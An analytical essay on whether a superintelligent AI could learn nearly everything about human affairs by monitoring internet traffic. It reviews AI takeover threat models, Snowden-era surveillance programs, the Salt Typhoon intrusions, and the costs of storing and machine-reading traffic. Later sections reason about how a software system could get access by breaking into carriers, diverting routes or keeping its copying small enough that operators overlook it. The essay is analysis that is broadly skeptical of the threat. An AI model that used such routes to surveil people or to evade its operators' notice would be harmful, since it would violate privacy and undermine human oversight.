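# Could a networked superintelligence gain near-total knowledge of human affairs by monitoring internet traffic?

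## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Some people who write about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) suppose that a superintelligent system with an internet connection could learn almost everything about human affairs, from the state of economies to the plans of governments and the details of private lives. They usually imagine the system copying data as it crosses the network and reading all of it. They tend to mention the idea only briefly, as one step in a longer account of how such a system might take power. The idea combines several claims about networks, encryption and prediction, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

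A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *The Power of Intelligence* considers an extreme version, with arbitrarily high cognitive ability and arbitrarily large memory and bandwidth, that is still "bound by the physical laws of our universe". This version is useful because anything it cannot do, a weaker system cannot do either. The essay also notes that people often tacitly assume a superintelligence's power would be practically unbounded. That assumption is doubtful for monitoring, because an eavesdropper is limited largely by what it can access. Greater intelligence does not let an observer of one cable see the traffic on others unless it finds a way to reach them.

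Near-total knowledge, a weaker standard than omniscience, means knowing most of what people have recorded, most of what is happening now and most of what will happen next.

### How data crosses the internet

The internet joins many separate networks owned and run by telephone companies, universities, cloud providers and others. When someone sends a photograph, the phone splits it into packets, blocks of data of at most about 1,500 bytes, and labels each with its source and destination addresses. Routers, the machines that connect the links, read the destination address and forward the packet toward it. Most links are optical fiber, with radio at the edges of the network. A packet may cross a dozen routers belonging to several companies.

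Most exchanges are between a client and a server. The client is a program on someone's device, such as a web browser, that sends a request. The server is a computer, usually in a data center, that replies. Even a message between two people in the same room normally passes through the messaging company's servers. An endpoint is any device or server where a message exists in readable form. Traffic is data moving between computers, such as a customer's request to see a bank balance. The bank's ledger is stored data, and a great deal of stored data seldom leaves the building that houses it.

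Every message has content, which is what it says, and metadata, which is other information about it, such as who sent it, to whom, when, and how large it was. If a recruiter emails someone a job offer, the offer is the content. The metadata might show that a recruiter at one company wrote to an engineer at a rival three times in a week, always late at night, and an observer could guess from this that the recruiter was trying to hire the engineer.

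An outsider can get other people's data by passive monitoring or by intrusion. Passive monitoring means copying traffic as it passes, without altering it or entering the computers at either end. For example, a device can split off a little of the light in a fiber, and the people communicating have almost no way to notice. Intrusion means breaking into a computer and reading what is stored there. It can reach text that was never sent, but the intruder needs a software flaw, a stolen password or a careless employee for each system, and may leave traces that defenders find.

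Encryption scrambles content so that only someone with the right key can restore it. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble. It is fast and protects most of the data on a connection, but both sides need the key beforehand, and a browser contacting a shop for the first time has no secure way to send one. Public-key methods solve this with a calculation that is easy to do and, as far as its designers know, impractical to undo. In a small example, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. One side picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, which is 8. The other side picks 7 and by the same steps sends 17. The first side then raises 17 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 7, and after dividing by 23 both have a remainder of 12. That shared number becomes the symmetric key. An eavesdropper who has seen 5, 23, 8 and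 17 could find the secrets by trying every possibility, but real systems use numbers too large for that to be practical. This process, called key exchange, does not hide the addresses on the packets, which routers need to deliver them.

### The premises

The argument for near-total knowledge through monitoring needs six things to be true.

1. The system has a connection to the internet.
2. The connection gives it sight of other people's traffic.
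3. It can store and read what it sees.
4. Encryption does not stop it.
5. The traffic contains what matters about human affairs.
6. Knowing the records means understanding affairs and predicting them.

Each of these conditions can fail while the other five hold. The internet connection is the easiest to grant, since developers already routinely give AI systems access to the web. It would fail only for a system whose operators kept it on isolated machines. But an ordinary connection delivers only the packets addressed to it, and other people's packets travel over other cables, so even a very fast home connection doesn't let someone see the neighbors' email.

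At least one surveillance state could not keep up with storing and reading what it collected. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes the Stasi, the East German secret police, which monitored phone calls, opened letters and by some estimates had more than a quarter of working-age adults as informants. Its paper files may have run to twenty billion pages, and information began to come in faster than any human organization could process it. The security writer Bruce Schneier, quoted in Werdmuller (2023), *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, argues that machine reading removes much of that bottleneck, because governments that already collect data in bulk will be able to have software summarize and classify it. His argument concerns material already collected in readable form, so it supports the premise about reading but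 does not show that a system could see the traffic or get past encryption.

If encryption holds, a system that copied every packet ever sent could still read only the metadata. Even a fully decrypted archive would lack any important matters that people settle face to face, on paper or in their own heads.

Some skeptics doubt that records can be turned into understanding. In *Google as God* (2013), Dirk Helbing, a physics-trained sociologist at ETH Zurich, objects that the computation required explodes with a system's size and complexity, so that supercomputers cannot even optimize a big city's traffic lights in real time. But finding the best plan for a city is harder than forecasting roughly where its traffic will be heavy, so the example is stronger evidence against perfect management of society than against useful prediction.

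The argument needs all six premises to be true, so it is less likely to hold than any one of them. Someone who gave each premise a 90 percent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all six together only about a 53 percent chance. But the premises are not independent. A system that was very good at breaking into computers would not need to see the cables or get through the encryption, since the endpoints hold messages in readable form. The conclusion could therefore be partly right even if the premises about cables and encryption were false. Each premise can also be partly true. A system might see a tenth of the world's traffic, read a tenth of that, and know a good deal about some countries and very little about others.

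### Records, the present and the future

"Knowing almost everything" can mean three different things, and success at one does not carry over to the next.

| | What people have recorded | What is happening now | What will happen next |
|---|---|---|---|
| An economy | Last year's invoices and tax returns | How much usable grain is in the warehouses this morning | Whether a particular bank fails next month |
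| A government | The minutes of a cabinet meeting | The concession a minister is privately ready to make | Whether the coalition lasts the winter |
| A private life | Messages, purchases and phone locations | Whether someone is content in a marriage | Whether they leave it |

The case for very broad knowledge is strongest for records, and it depends little on interception. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines a crackdown on protesters in an American city, in which federal agencies match public social media posts against bulk datasets they bought legally. In this scenario, someone who once linked a TikTok account to a shop for a discount has tied an anonymous profile to a real name, and perhaps to a home address. The events are invented, but Ball argues that the technology they would require already exists and is widely used. Anthropic, the AI company,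 made the general point in a February 2026 statement about its dealings with the US Department of War, saying that powerful AI can assemble scattered and individually harmless data into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". "Comprehensive" is a strong word here, because the picture would cover only what the person's devices and accounts had logged, and would be thin for someone who uses few of either.

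The present is harder to know from records, because a record is evidence about the moment when somebody made it. A warehouse ledger can go on showing 400 tons of grain after a third of it has rotted. A minister may keep setting out the official position in a negotiation by email long after privately giving up on it. To know the present, a system needs records that are recent and honestly kept, or an independent way to check them, such as a satellite, a camera or a person on the spot.

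Whether someone can know the future depends on what exactly they want to know. Russell could say almost a year ahead which class he would be teaching and in which room at Berkeley, but not where he would be standing to the nearest millimeter. A record such as a timetable can answer some questions about the future, but may not be enough for others. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that physics rules out certain forecasts at any level of intelligence.

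### Who has made the claim, and how strongly

Serious authors usually claim less than omniscience. The closest claim to it comes from a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a pseudonymous writer, A. Nobody, about whether billionaires could survive if an artificial general intelligence (a system with at least human ability across the board) tried to wipe out humanity. The first step in the post's extermination plan is "Comprehensive Real-Time Tracking" of every human being on Earth. The system would monitor communications and draw on government databases, company databases, satellites and medical records, with drones to find anyone who had left no trail. The post later asserts that every move humans could make "has already been anticipated, modeled, and neutralized", so the claim covers records, the present and the future. Network monitoring is only one of the plan's five data sources,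 and the post does not explain how the system would see the communications or get into the databases. It assumes that superintelligence brings this access, which is the point in dispute.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the strongest recent claim by a prominent figure in the field. He writes that sufficiently powerful AI could probably compromise any computer system in the world, and could use that access to "read and make sense of all the world's electronic communications". It could do the same with spoken conversations if someone could build or commandeer enough recording devices. He thinks it might even list everyone who disagrees with a government, including people who had never said so, which would require inferring their views as well as reading records.

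The passage gives only limited support to the argument from monitoring, for two reasons. First, Amodei is describing breaking into systems, which does not require monitoring internet traffic. Second, he has in mind a state with the most powerful AI in the world, whose rivals cannot defend themselves because they have nothing comparable. He concedes in a footnote that attack and defense might otherwise be more evenly matched. He offers the claim as a warning, and his wording ("could likely") presents it as a judgment, with no technical argument behind it.

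Russell reaches a similar image by scaling up one human ability, reading, until a machine can read every book ever written in a few hours. By the same reasoning, he writes, it could watch the world through satellites and hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras and listen to all the world's radio stations and phone conversations. More chips would let the machine process more phone calls, but it would still need access to them, and Russell does not say who would provide it. He also concludes only that the machine would understand the world in more detail than any human could hope to, and a well-run statistics office might already meet that standard on some subjects. Two pages later he calls it a "common mistake" to credit superintelligent systems with "godlike powers of omniscience".

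The word omniscience has a longer history in writing about data collection by people. Helbing reports a "dream" that humans could create a God-like omniscience, and as evidence that officials took it seriously, he quotes Ira "Gus" Hunt, then the CIA's chief technology officer. Hunt said in 2013 that the agency tries to collect everything and keep it forever, because "you can't connect dots you don't have", and that computing on all human-generated information was "very nearly within our grasp". The ambition was to process the data with ordinary computers. Helbing discusses this dream to argue that a society run on such knowledge cannot work.

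The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen predicts that people and machines linked by the internet will form a "global brain" that shows a pragmatic version of the divine attributes, including omniscience, within a few decades. He welcomes this. The abstract of *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* defines omniscience as "knowing everything needed to solve our problems". By that definition, a global brain would need to know how to cure a disease, but not necessarily what a particular family said at home.

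Some older predictions resemble this claim only loosely. In 1995 the psychologist Robert Epstein told *Wired* that novelists writing about AI had overlooked the internet, according to the Elon/Pew Predictions Database, an archive of early internet forecasts. He said that AIs in constant contact with one another would amount to "a world mind". Epstein was describing machines that exchange data among themselves, and his prediction doesn't mention them reading anyone else's data.

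The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the best-known account of how a superintelligence might take over, does not include all-embracing knowledge among its "cognitive superpowers", which are abilities that substantially exceed the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists these superpowers as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Surveillance comes up once, alongside military force and space transport, as something that technology research could produce. Holden Karnofsky gives much the same list in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, including the ability to hack into human-built software across the world. Hacking on that scale would bring in an enormous amount of information, but Karnofsky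 lists it as a means of taking control. He also argues that AIs of merely human ability could defeat humanity by force of numbers, without any superpowers.

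## How much internet traffic could one system see?

An ordinary internet connection delivers only the packets addressed to it, so connecting a superintelligence to the internet would not by itself let it see the internet's traffic.

On an open wireless network in a café, any laptop in range can pick up the other customers' packets, because radio spreads in every direction. Optical fiber keeps the signal inside the cable. To monitor traffic outside open wireless networks, an observer must control a cable, a router or a building that the packets pass through.

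### Where the positions are and who holds them

Suppose someone in Lagos sends a photograph to a friend in São Paulo through a messaging app. A Nigerian mobile carrier takes the packets from the phone to the coast, and a submarine cable carries them to one of the messaging company's data centers, perhaps in Europe. The company sends the photograph across the Atlantic on its own network and hands it to a Brazilian carrier for delivery. Any of these firms could copy the packets, as could a government with the power to give them orders, but none of them would see a message between two people in Seoul.

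The carriers at the edges see everything their own subscribers send and receive. The largest national carriers also carry traffic for smaller networks, so they see more. A foreign company can hold such a position too. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds*, reports that House investigators found three Chinese state-owned carriers still had equipment, data-center space and network connections in the United States. How much those carriers could see would depend on how much traffic other networks routed through them.

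Exchange points are sites where many networks plug into shared equipment to swap traffic directly. One of the largest is in Frankfurt. Germany's foreign intelligence service has copied traffic there under legal orders, and in 2018 the Federal Administrative Court rejected a lawsuit by the operator, DE-CIX, to stop the copying. But two networks that exchange a lot of data often run a private cable between their own routers, and a tap on the shared equipment would miss the traffic on that cable.

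Submarine cables carry nearly all international data traffic, according to Digital Watch's *Submarine cables keep the global internet running*. There are only a few hundred, and they come ashore at known places, so they are attractive to an eavesdropper. But each cable contains multiple fibers. Older cables might have four pairs and new ones can have up to 24, according to an industry executive quoted in Fierce Network's *Subsea cables become a hotbed of AI network activity*. Each fiber carries many channels of light in different colors. Someone who tapped one pair in a 24-pair cable would have access to about 4 percent of its fibers.

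Large content and cloud companies now dominate these routes. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta accounted for a negligible share of international bandwidth in 2010 and now account for about 75 percent, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscalers Dominance of Subsea Cable Capacity to Increase in the AI Era*, which draws on data from the research firm TeleGeography. In *A (Refreshed) List of Content Providers' Submarine Cable Holdings*, TeleGeography's Alan Mauldin puts the international capacity of content networks at 6.3 petabits (6.3 million billion bits) per second in 2025, more than triple the 2021 figure. Actual traffic is smaller than this capacity. Even on the major cable routes, use has only recently passed half of what the cables could carry, according to TeleGeography's *Building Tomorrow's Internet* (2026).

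This shift has moved a good deal of traffic away from the telephone companies that intelligence agencies traditionally worked with. The content companies are best placed on the long-distance routes, but they still rely on carriers for much of the overland network and the last stretch to homes and offices.

They also keep much of their traffic off long-distance routes. A video service stores copies of popular films in caches, which are servers placed inside or near the networks of local internet providers. When someone in Lyon watches one of those films, the data may travel only across the city. An observer monitoring every Atlantic cable would see the film cross once, when the company filled the cache, but not who watched it.

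Still more data never reaches a public link. A web search can set off messages among hundreds of servers in the same building. Cisco, the network equipment maker, forecast in 2018 that by 2021 about 72 percent of data-center traffic would stay inside the data center, with about 14 percent going to other data centers and 15 percent to users. Much of the internal traffic comes from machines copying and sorting data, so the 72 percent figure doesn't measure how much of what people say an outside observer would miss. But the records of a bank or a hospital may move only between servers in one room. Many companies also run internal networks for payroll or factory machinery, and governments keep classified systems on separate networks.

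### What the 2013 disclosures revealed

No known observer has held more of these positions than the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British partner, GCHQ. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of the agencies' internal documents. The documents described two kinds of NSA program, which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a US federal watchdog, distinguished in a 2014 report. One collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, and the other collected the content of calls and emails where the target was a foreigner abroad. The second program operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and includes PRISM and Upstream.

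| Program | Means of access | Scale | How long data stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM (NSA) | Internet companies hand over targets' communications under legal orders | Nine companies; about 91 percent of internet communications acquired under Section 702 in 2011 | Generally up to five years |
| Upstream (NSA) | US telecommunications companies filter traffic at major switches on the backbone, the long-distance core of the network | About 9 percent of the same total | Generally up to two years |
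| Tempora (GCHQ) | Companies provide access to fibers landing in Britain | More than 200 links tapped, at least 46 processed at a time | Three days for content, 30 days for metadata |
| XKeyscore (NSA) | Search software runs at the places where the agency and its partners collect data | About 150 sites and more than 700 servers in 2008 | Usually three to five days for content, 30 days for metadata |

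The percentages for PRISM and Upstream come from a 2011 opinion of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which oversees the program in secret. The court put the total at more than 250 million internet communications a year. So when the NSA could use either method, it got about ten times as many communications from companies' servers as from the backbone. The comparison counts only what the agency kept after filtering. Upstream equipment had to examine far more traffic to find the messages the agency wanted.

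Tempora came closer to the popular image of copying everything. The Guardian reported in June 2013 that each tapped link carried 10 gigabits per second, so together they could in theory have delivered more than 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a day. GCHQ discarded some high-volume material, such as large file downloads, and kept the rest for a few days so that analysts could search it. In 2015 the British parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee estimated that about 100,000 such links made up the core of the internet, so 200 links would be 0.2 percent of the total. The committee reported that GCHQ's bulk interception covered a very small percentage of them.

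XKeyscore searched internet traffic that other systems had tapped. An analyst typed a query, such as an email address, and the software ran it at every site and returned the matches. Some sites received more than 20 terabytes a day and could store the content for only 24 hours.

The agencies also tapped the private networks of content companies. In October 2013 the Washington Post described a joint program, MUSCULAR, that copied data from the fibers connecting Google's and Yahoo's data centers outside the United States. One document listed 181 million new records in 30 days. Both companies responded by encrypting those connections, so the agencies lost readable content but kept their access to the fibers.

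In August 2013 the NSA stated that it "touches" about 1.6 percent of the data the internet carries each day and selects 0.025 percent of that for review. But most internet data is not correspondence. Netflix and YouTube alone accounted for about half of peak download traffic in North America that year, according to the network company Sandvine. An agency that ignored video could therefore handle 1.6 percent of the data and a much larger share of the world's email. The NSA did not explain what "touches" meant, so outsiders cannot work out how much larger.

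The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute that wants tighter limits on Section 702 surveillance, says the government scans nearly all communications that enter or leave the United States over the backbone and acquires hundreds of millions of them a year. The government and PCLOB say Section 702 does not allow bulk collection. The two descriptions are compatible, since a filter can examine every packet on a link and keep only those belonging to named targets. The scanning matters more for a superintelligence, because a system with the same access and no legal limits could change the filter.

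*25 Years of Mass Surveillance Is Enough* (Schneier and Cohn, 2026) quotes an internal NSA presentation with the slogans "Collect it All" and "Know it All". That ambition is close to the near-total knowledge imagined for a superintelligence. The agency had a budget of roughly $10 billion a year, the cooperation of the largest American carriers and several allied governments, and a large share of the world's traffic passing through the United States. It still saw only part of the traffic, and it kept most of what it copied in bulk for only days.

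### The position in 2025 and 2026

No comparable leak has shown which links the agencies tap today. Most of the public evidence comes from official reports on Section 702, which don't cover the NSA's collection abroad under presidential authority or anything GCHQ does.

Those reports describe a program that is growing but still selective. ODNI's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), from the office that oversees US intelligence agencies, estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, 20 percent more than in 2024 and about one for every 23,000 people on Earth. The agencies hold messages from many more people than that, because each target writes to others. Upstream has become narrower in one respect. Until 2017 the NSA also collected messages that merely mentioned a target's address or phone number. PCLOB's *Report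 on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) confirms that the NSA has not resumed this and that a 2024 law forbids it.

Selective access can still be very valuable. PCLOB's staff found that NSA reporting from Section 702 contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief in 2025. A system that watched a few hundred thousand well-chosen people might therefore learn a great deal about governments but almost nothing about most people's private lives.

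The agencies' access also depends on law. Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that collection can continue for up to a year after the existing court approval, which was reportedly granted in March 2026. After that, unless Congress acts, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target. The Brennan Center calculates that the approval runs out on March 17, 2027, according to anoni.net's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), and in mid-November Congress had not decided whether to renew the law in its annual defense bill. If the approval runs out without a renewal, American companies will no longer have to hand over data on the same terms, even though the NSA's computers and analysts will be just as capable as before.

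### Access by intrusion

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into carriers it neither owned nor had any legal power over. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group breached at least nine major US telecommunications and broadband providers, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen, and targeted the phones of leading politicians, among them Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The wider campaign compromised hundreds of companies, according to *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (SC Media, 2026).

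In a joint statement in November 2024, US authorities said the intruders had stolen large numbers of customers' call records, which are metadata. They had also obtained the content of private communications from a limited number of targets, mostly people in government or politics, and copied some information about court-ordered wiretaps. Nothing in the public record suggests that they copied the carriers' internet traffic in bulk.

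The case is the best evidence that an observer with no official standing can gain positions of this kind, including several at once. US officials estimated in December 2024 that the campaign had been under way for one to two years. Gallagher describes a report commissioned by the US cybersecurity agency in June 2022, which found "major structural vulnerabilities" in the national networks and which the agency kept from the public for four years. However, the intruders were a well-resourced group working carrier by carrier, and breaking into one company's network did not let them see traffic that never crossed it.

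T-Mobile noticed them early. SC Media reports that after months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. The company largely avoided a wider breach.

### The odds of seeing a given message

An observer with a small share of the links can see a surprisingly large share of messages, because each message crosses several links and the observer needs only one of them. Suppose an observer watches 5 percent of links, and a flow (the stream of packets in one exchange, such as a download or a call) crosses ten. The chance that any one link is unwatched is 0.95. If the links are independent, the chance that all ten are unwatched is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 0.60. The chance of seeing the flow at least once is the remainder:

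1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or 40 percent.

In practice, an observer's chances of tapping different links are not independent. A carrier that lets an agency watch one of its routers may let it watch them all, and a flow may cross six of that carrier's links in a row. The agency then sees the same flow six times, which is hardly better than seeing it once, and misses flows that use only other carriers. If the observer has all ten links on some paths and none on the rest, its chance of seeing a given flow falls from 40 percent to 5 percent. If it spreads its taps so that no flow crosses two of them, the chance rises to 50 percent. These are the lowest and highest values possible with a 5 percent chance at each of ten links.

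But an observer can see more by choosing busy links than by picking links at random. Suppose an international path has ten links. Nine each have a 5 percent chance of being monitored, and the tenth is an ocean crossing where the observer covers half the traffic. If these chances are independent, the chance of seeing the flow is 1 − (0.95^9 × 0.5), or about 68 percent. This is why Britain's location was so useful to GCHQ. If Tempora's 200 links had been a random 0.2 percent of the core, GCHQ would have had only a 2 percent chance of seeing a ten-link flow. But many transatlantic cables land in Britain, so its chance of seeing a message between Europe and America was surely far higher.

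Caches lower the chance of seeing traffic because they shorten its path. A film sent from a server across town might cross only three links, so the same 5 percent coverage gives a 14 percent chance of seeing it. If all three links belong to a local provider where the observer has no access, the chance is zero.

For a well-placed observer, 40 percent is probably too low for international traffic and too high for local traffic. It is also a misleading guide to what the observer would know about individuals. If each of a person's flows took a new random route with a 40 percent chance of detection, the observer would have a more than 99 percent chance of catching at least one of any ten flows. But a person's phone uses the same carrier and much the same routes every day, so an observer might see nearly everything one person sends abroad and nothing from their neighbor for years. Replies can also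 travel back by a different route, in which case the observer sees only one side of the exchange.

### What could a software system obtain by itself?

The agencies got access to traffic through court orders, contracts, engineers and equipment in other people's buildings. A software system starts with none of these. It could rent servers in many countries, but each would receive only its own packets, not those of other customers' machines. With money, it could run a service that people choose to send their traffic through, such as a virtual private network (VPN), which relays its customers' connections. A popular VPN would carry a lot of traffic, but only from its own customers.

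The system might also go beyond passive monitoring and try to divert traffic to itself. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, and a false announcement can divert packets. In April 2010 China Telecom, probably by mistake, announced routes for about 15 percent of the internet's address blocks, and for about 18 minutes some traffic, including some bound for US government sites, went through China. The share of actual traffic diverted was much smaller than 15 percent, and outside engineers spotted it the same day because such announcements are visible to other networks.

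That leaves two realistic ways for the system to monitor traffic widely. A government or large company could share its existing access with the system. Or the system could break into carriers, as Salt Typhoon did, and a superintelligence would presumably be better at this than any human group. It would not need to install new hardware at every site, because carriers' equipment can already copy selected traffic to comply with wiretap orders.

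Whether operators would notice the copying depends mostly on how much traffic the system copied. An agency that splits the light in a fiber and runs its own cable to a nearby room adds nothing to the carrier's load, but an intruder using only software has to send the copies out over the network. A full 10-gigabit link carries 108 terabytes a day, and sending out a complete copy takes another 10 gigabits per second of capacity. Carriers monitor the load on their links closely because they use it for planning and billing. If a route is already half full, sending a complete copy of its traffic the same way would use up all the spare capacity.

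Call records are far smaller. If a carrier had 100 million customers who each generated 20 records a day, at 200 bytes a record, the day's records would total 400 gigabytes. Sending them out evenly over a day would use less than half a percent of a 10-gigabit link's capacity, which an operator could easily overlook.

A capable system would probably search the traffic where it was and send out only the results, as the NSA did with XKeyscore, rather than copy everything in bulk. That would solve much of the bandwidth problem, but it would need computers at each site. The NSA had installed more than 700 servers for XKeyscore by 2008, when the internet carried far less data. An intruder would have to use the carriers' own machines, and the more traffic it searched, the more processing power it would use and the more likely the staff would be to notice.

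## Could it store and read what it saw?

An observer with taps in the right places still has to handle the volume of data passing through them. The world's total traffic is an upper limit on that volume, though no observer could see all of it.

### The volume and make-up of traffic

Internet users sent and received about 8.8 zettabytes in 2025, according to *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Fixed connections carried 7.3 zettabytes and mobile networks 1.5. A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes, so the total is about 24 billion gigabytes a day, or about 4 gigabytes for each of the 6.1 billion people ITU (2026) counts as online that year. ITU estimates much of this traffic, because only 29 percent of countries report fixed traffic and 37 percent report mobile traffic. Fixed traffic grew by about 18 percent in a year.

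Most internet traffic is video. Video made up 76 percent of all data on mobile networks at the end of 2025, according to *Online Video Statistics 2026 (Viewing & Streaming)* (2026), and the equipment maker Ericsson expects 80 percent by the end of 2028. Video is also the largest category across fixed and mobile networks together, according to AppLogic Networks' *Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2025). Much of the rest is photographs, games, software updates and backups. Bots generated a significant part of the traffic that the network company Cloudflare handled in 2025, according to TechRadar's *Cloudflare report reveals global internet internet traffic grew 19% in 2025*.

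The text people send one another takes up very little storage. In 2020 Facebook said its messaging service WhatsApp was delivering about 100 billion messages a day. A token, the unit of text a language model reads, is about three quarters of an English word. If each message is 20 tokens long, a day's messages total 2 trillion tokens. At roughly 4 bytes a token, that is 8 terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive and is about one part in 3 million of a day's internet traffic. Messages are bigger in transit because each also carries addresses and other overhead, but even at a hundred times the size they would be a tiny share of traffic.

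### Keeping a copy

Storing all internet traffic is out of reach for now. The research firm IDC estimated that the world's storage devices, including phones, laptops and data centers, could hold 6.7 zettabytes in 2020, and forecast growth of about 19 percent a year to 2025. If that forecast was right, total capacity in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes, most of it already in use. A year's traffic would fill more than half of that total, and an observer would need about 800,000 new 30-terabyte drives every day to store it.

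Moving a full copy elsewhere would be just as hard. Twenty-four exabytes a day averages 2.2 petabits per second, about a third of the 6.3 petabits per second of international capacity that the big content companies held in 2025. Evening peaks would need more. Copying would also turn local traffic into long-distance traffic. A film sent only across Lyon would have to cross an ocean if the observer wanted all its copies in one place. Capacity is getting cheaper, according to TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2026* (2026), but traffic is growing too.

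An observer would therefore have to discard most of the data where it was collected, as GCHQ did with large downloads. AppLogic Networks, which sells network operators software that recognizes which application a connection belongs to, says in its *2026 Global Internet Phenomena Report* (2026) that it can classify more than 95 percent of traffic. A filter of this kind could discard a film without anyone decrypting or watching it. Discarding three quarters of all traffic would still leave 6 exabytes a day, enough to fill 200,000 drives, so the observer would have to discard much more than that.

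Encryption makes it harder to choose what to store. If a million people watch the same film over unencrypted connections, an observer can keep one copy and a list of viewers. If each connection is encrypted with its own key, the copies all look different, and software cannot recognize them as duplicates by comparing the data. The observer also cannot search encrypted messages for interesting words before deciding which to keep, so it has to choose by address, time and size.

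Once someone has the readable text, storing it is not a problem. A year of the chat messages in the example would take about 3 petabytes, or roughly 100 drives. Speech needs more space. Suppose 5 billion people each spend 10 minutes a day on calls. Each call involves two of them, so that makes 25 billion minutes of conversation a day. Compressed to 24 kilobits per second, the recordings would take up 4.5 petabytes a day, or about 150 drives. A large company could afford that. More than a decade ago, the NSA was recording nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and keeping the audio for 30 days, according to documents from the Snowden collection. With about 400,000 inhabitants and the same assumptions about calls, a month of that audio would take up about 11 terabytes.

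### The price of reading

The table estimates the cost of having a language model read one day of the world's chat, email and phone calls once. The counts, lengths and prices are round assumptions. The lower price represents a small, cheap model and the higher price a more capable one, though the strongest models can cost several times more. Each estimate is proportional to the count, length and price used to calculate it.

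| | Assumed daily volume | Tokens | At $0.03 per million | At $2 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 100 billion messages of 20 tokens | 2 trillion | $60,000 | $4 million |
| Email | 350 billion messages of 200 tokens | 70 trillion | $2.1 million | $140 million |
| Calls, already transcribed | 25 billion minutes at 200 tokens a minute | 5 trillion | $150,000 | $10 million |

With the cheap model, the three together cost about $2.3 million a day, or $840 million a year. That is less than a tenth of the roughly $10 billion the NSA spent in 2013. With the more capable model, they cost about $56 billion a year, which no intelligence agency could easily pay. But most email is spam, advertising and automatic notices, which ordinary filters can remove cheaply. If people wrote only a tenth of all email, the daily email bill would fall to $210,000 with the cheap model and $14 million with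 the more capable one.

The computing power exists as well. Google said in October 2025 that its services were processing more than 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, or about 43 trillion a day. A day's chat, calls and human-written email (a tenth of all email) would come to 14 trillion tokens.

Transcribing calls would cost more than reading the transcripts. When OpenAI launched its Whisper speech recognition service in 2023, it charged 0.6 cents a minute, or 36 cents an hour. At that price, transcribing a day of the world's calls would cost $150 million. At 4 cents an hour, a plausible price for a more efficient system, it would cost about $17 million, still more than the $10 million needed to read the transcripts with the better model.

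A system could save money by reading in stages. The cheap model would read all 2 trillion tokens of chat for $60,000 and pass the most interesting 1 percent to the better model, which would cost another $40,000. But the better model could not catch anything the cheap one had missed. A message such as "the parcel is with your aunt" might be very important, but a small model reading it in isolation would have no basis for selecting it.

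Understanding how messages fit together also takes much more than reading each one once. The aunt message makes sense only alongside other messages, perhaps from other people. A system could not check every combination. A billion people form about 500 quadrillion pairs, and processing just 100 tokens for each pair would cost $1.5 trillion at the cheap rate. The system would need an index that uses shared contacts, places or subjects to pick out the pairs worth comparing. Search engines work in a similar way, and this method works well when the connection leaves some trace in the index. A more intelligent system could choose better pairs, but it would still leave almost all of them unexamined.

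So volume no longer protects text from anyone who can get it in readable form. It still protects speech a little, mainly because of the cost of transcription, and it protects most video. Russell's machine, for example, would watch hundreds of millions of surveillance cameras. If 500 million cameras ran all day and a model needed 100 tokens for each second of footage, it would read more than 4 quadrillion tokens a day. That would cost $130 million a day with the cheap model and $8.6 billion with the better one. Software could cut the cost sharply by skipping the hours when nothing moves. Much of the footage also stays on a recorder in the building and never becomes internet traffic.

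An observer would not need to store every stream of a popular film, because it would learn hardly anything from watching the same film a million times. It could record who watched the film in a few bytes. Volume is a greater obstacle with video calls, home cameras and raw data from machines, because each recording is different and nobody knows in advance which minute matters.

Volume could also protect text again. The models that can read text in bulk can also write it in bulk, so people who expected an eavesdropper could use them to generate thousands of plausible decoys for each real message. The eavesdropper would then have to spend computing power reading them all and working out which were real.

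### Surveillance, spying and human labor

In *AI and Spying*, Schneier explains why automated reading matters by distinguishing surveillance from spying. A private detective hired to put someone under surveillance would report where the person went, whom they talked to and what they bought. One hired to spy on them would bug the house, tap the phone and report what was said. The internet greatly reduced the work of surveillance, because phones, payment cards and apps record movements, purchases and contacts automatically. Spying still took a lot of human labor, because someone had to listen to the conversations and make sense of them.

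The 100 billion chat messages in the example contain about 1.5 trillion words. Reading them each day would take 12.5 million people working eight-hour shifts at 250 words a minute. Listening takes longer, and the calls would occupy another 52 million people. At $20 an hour, the chat readers alone would cost $2 billion a day, compared with $60,000 for the cheap model.

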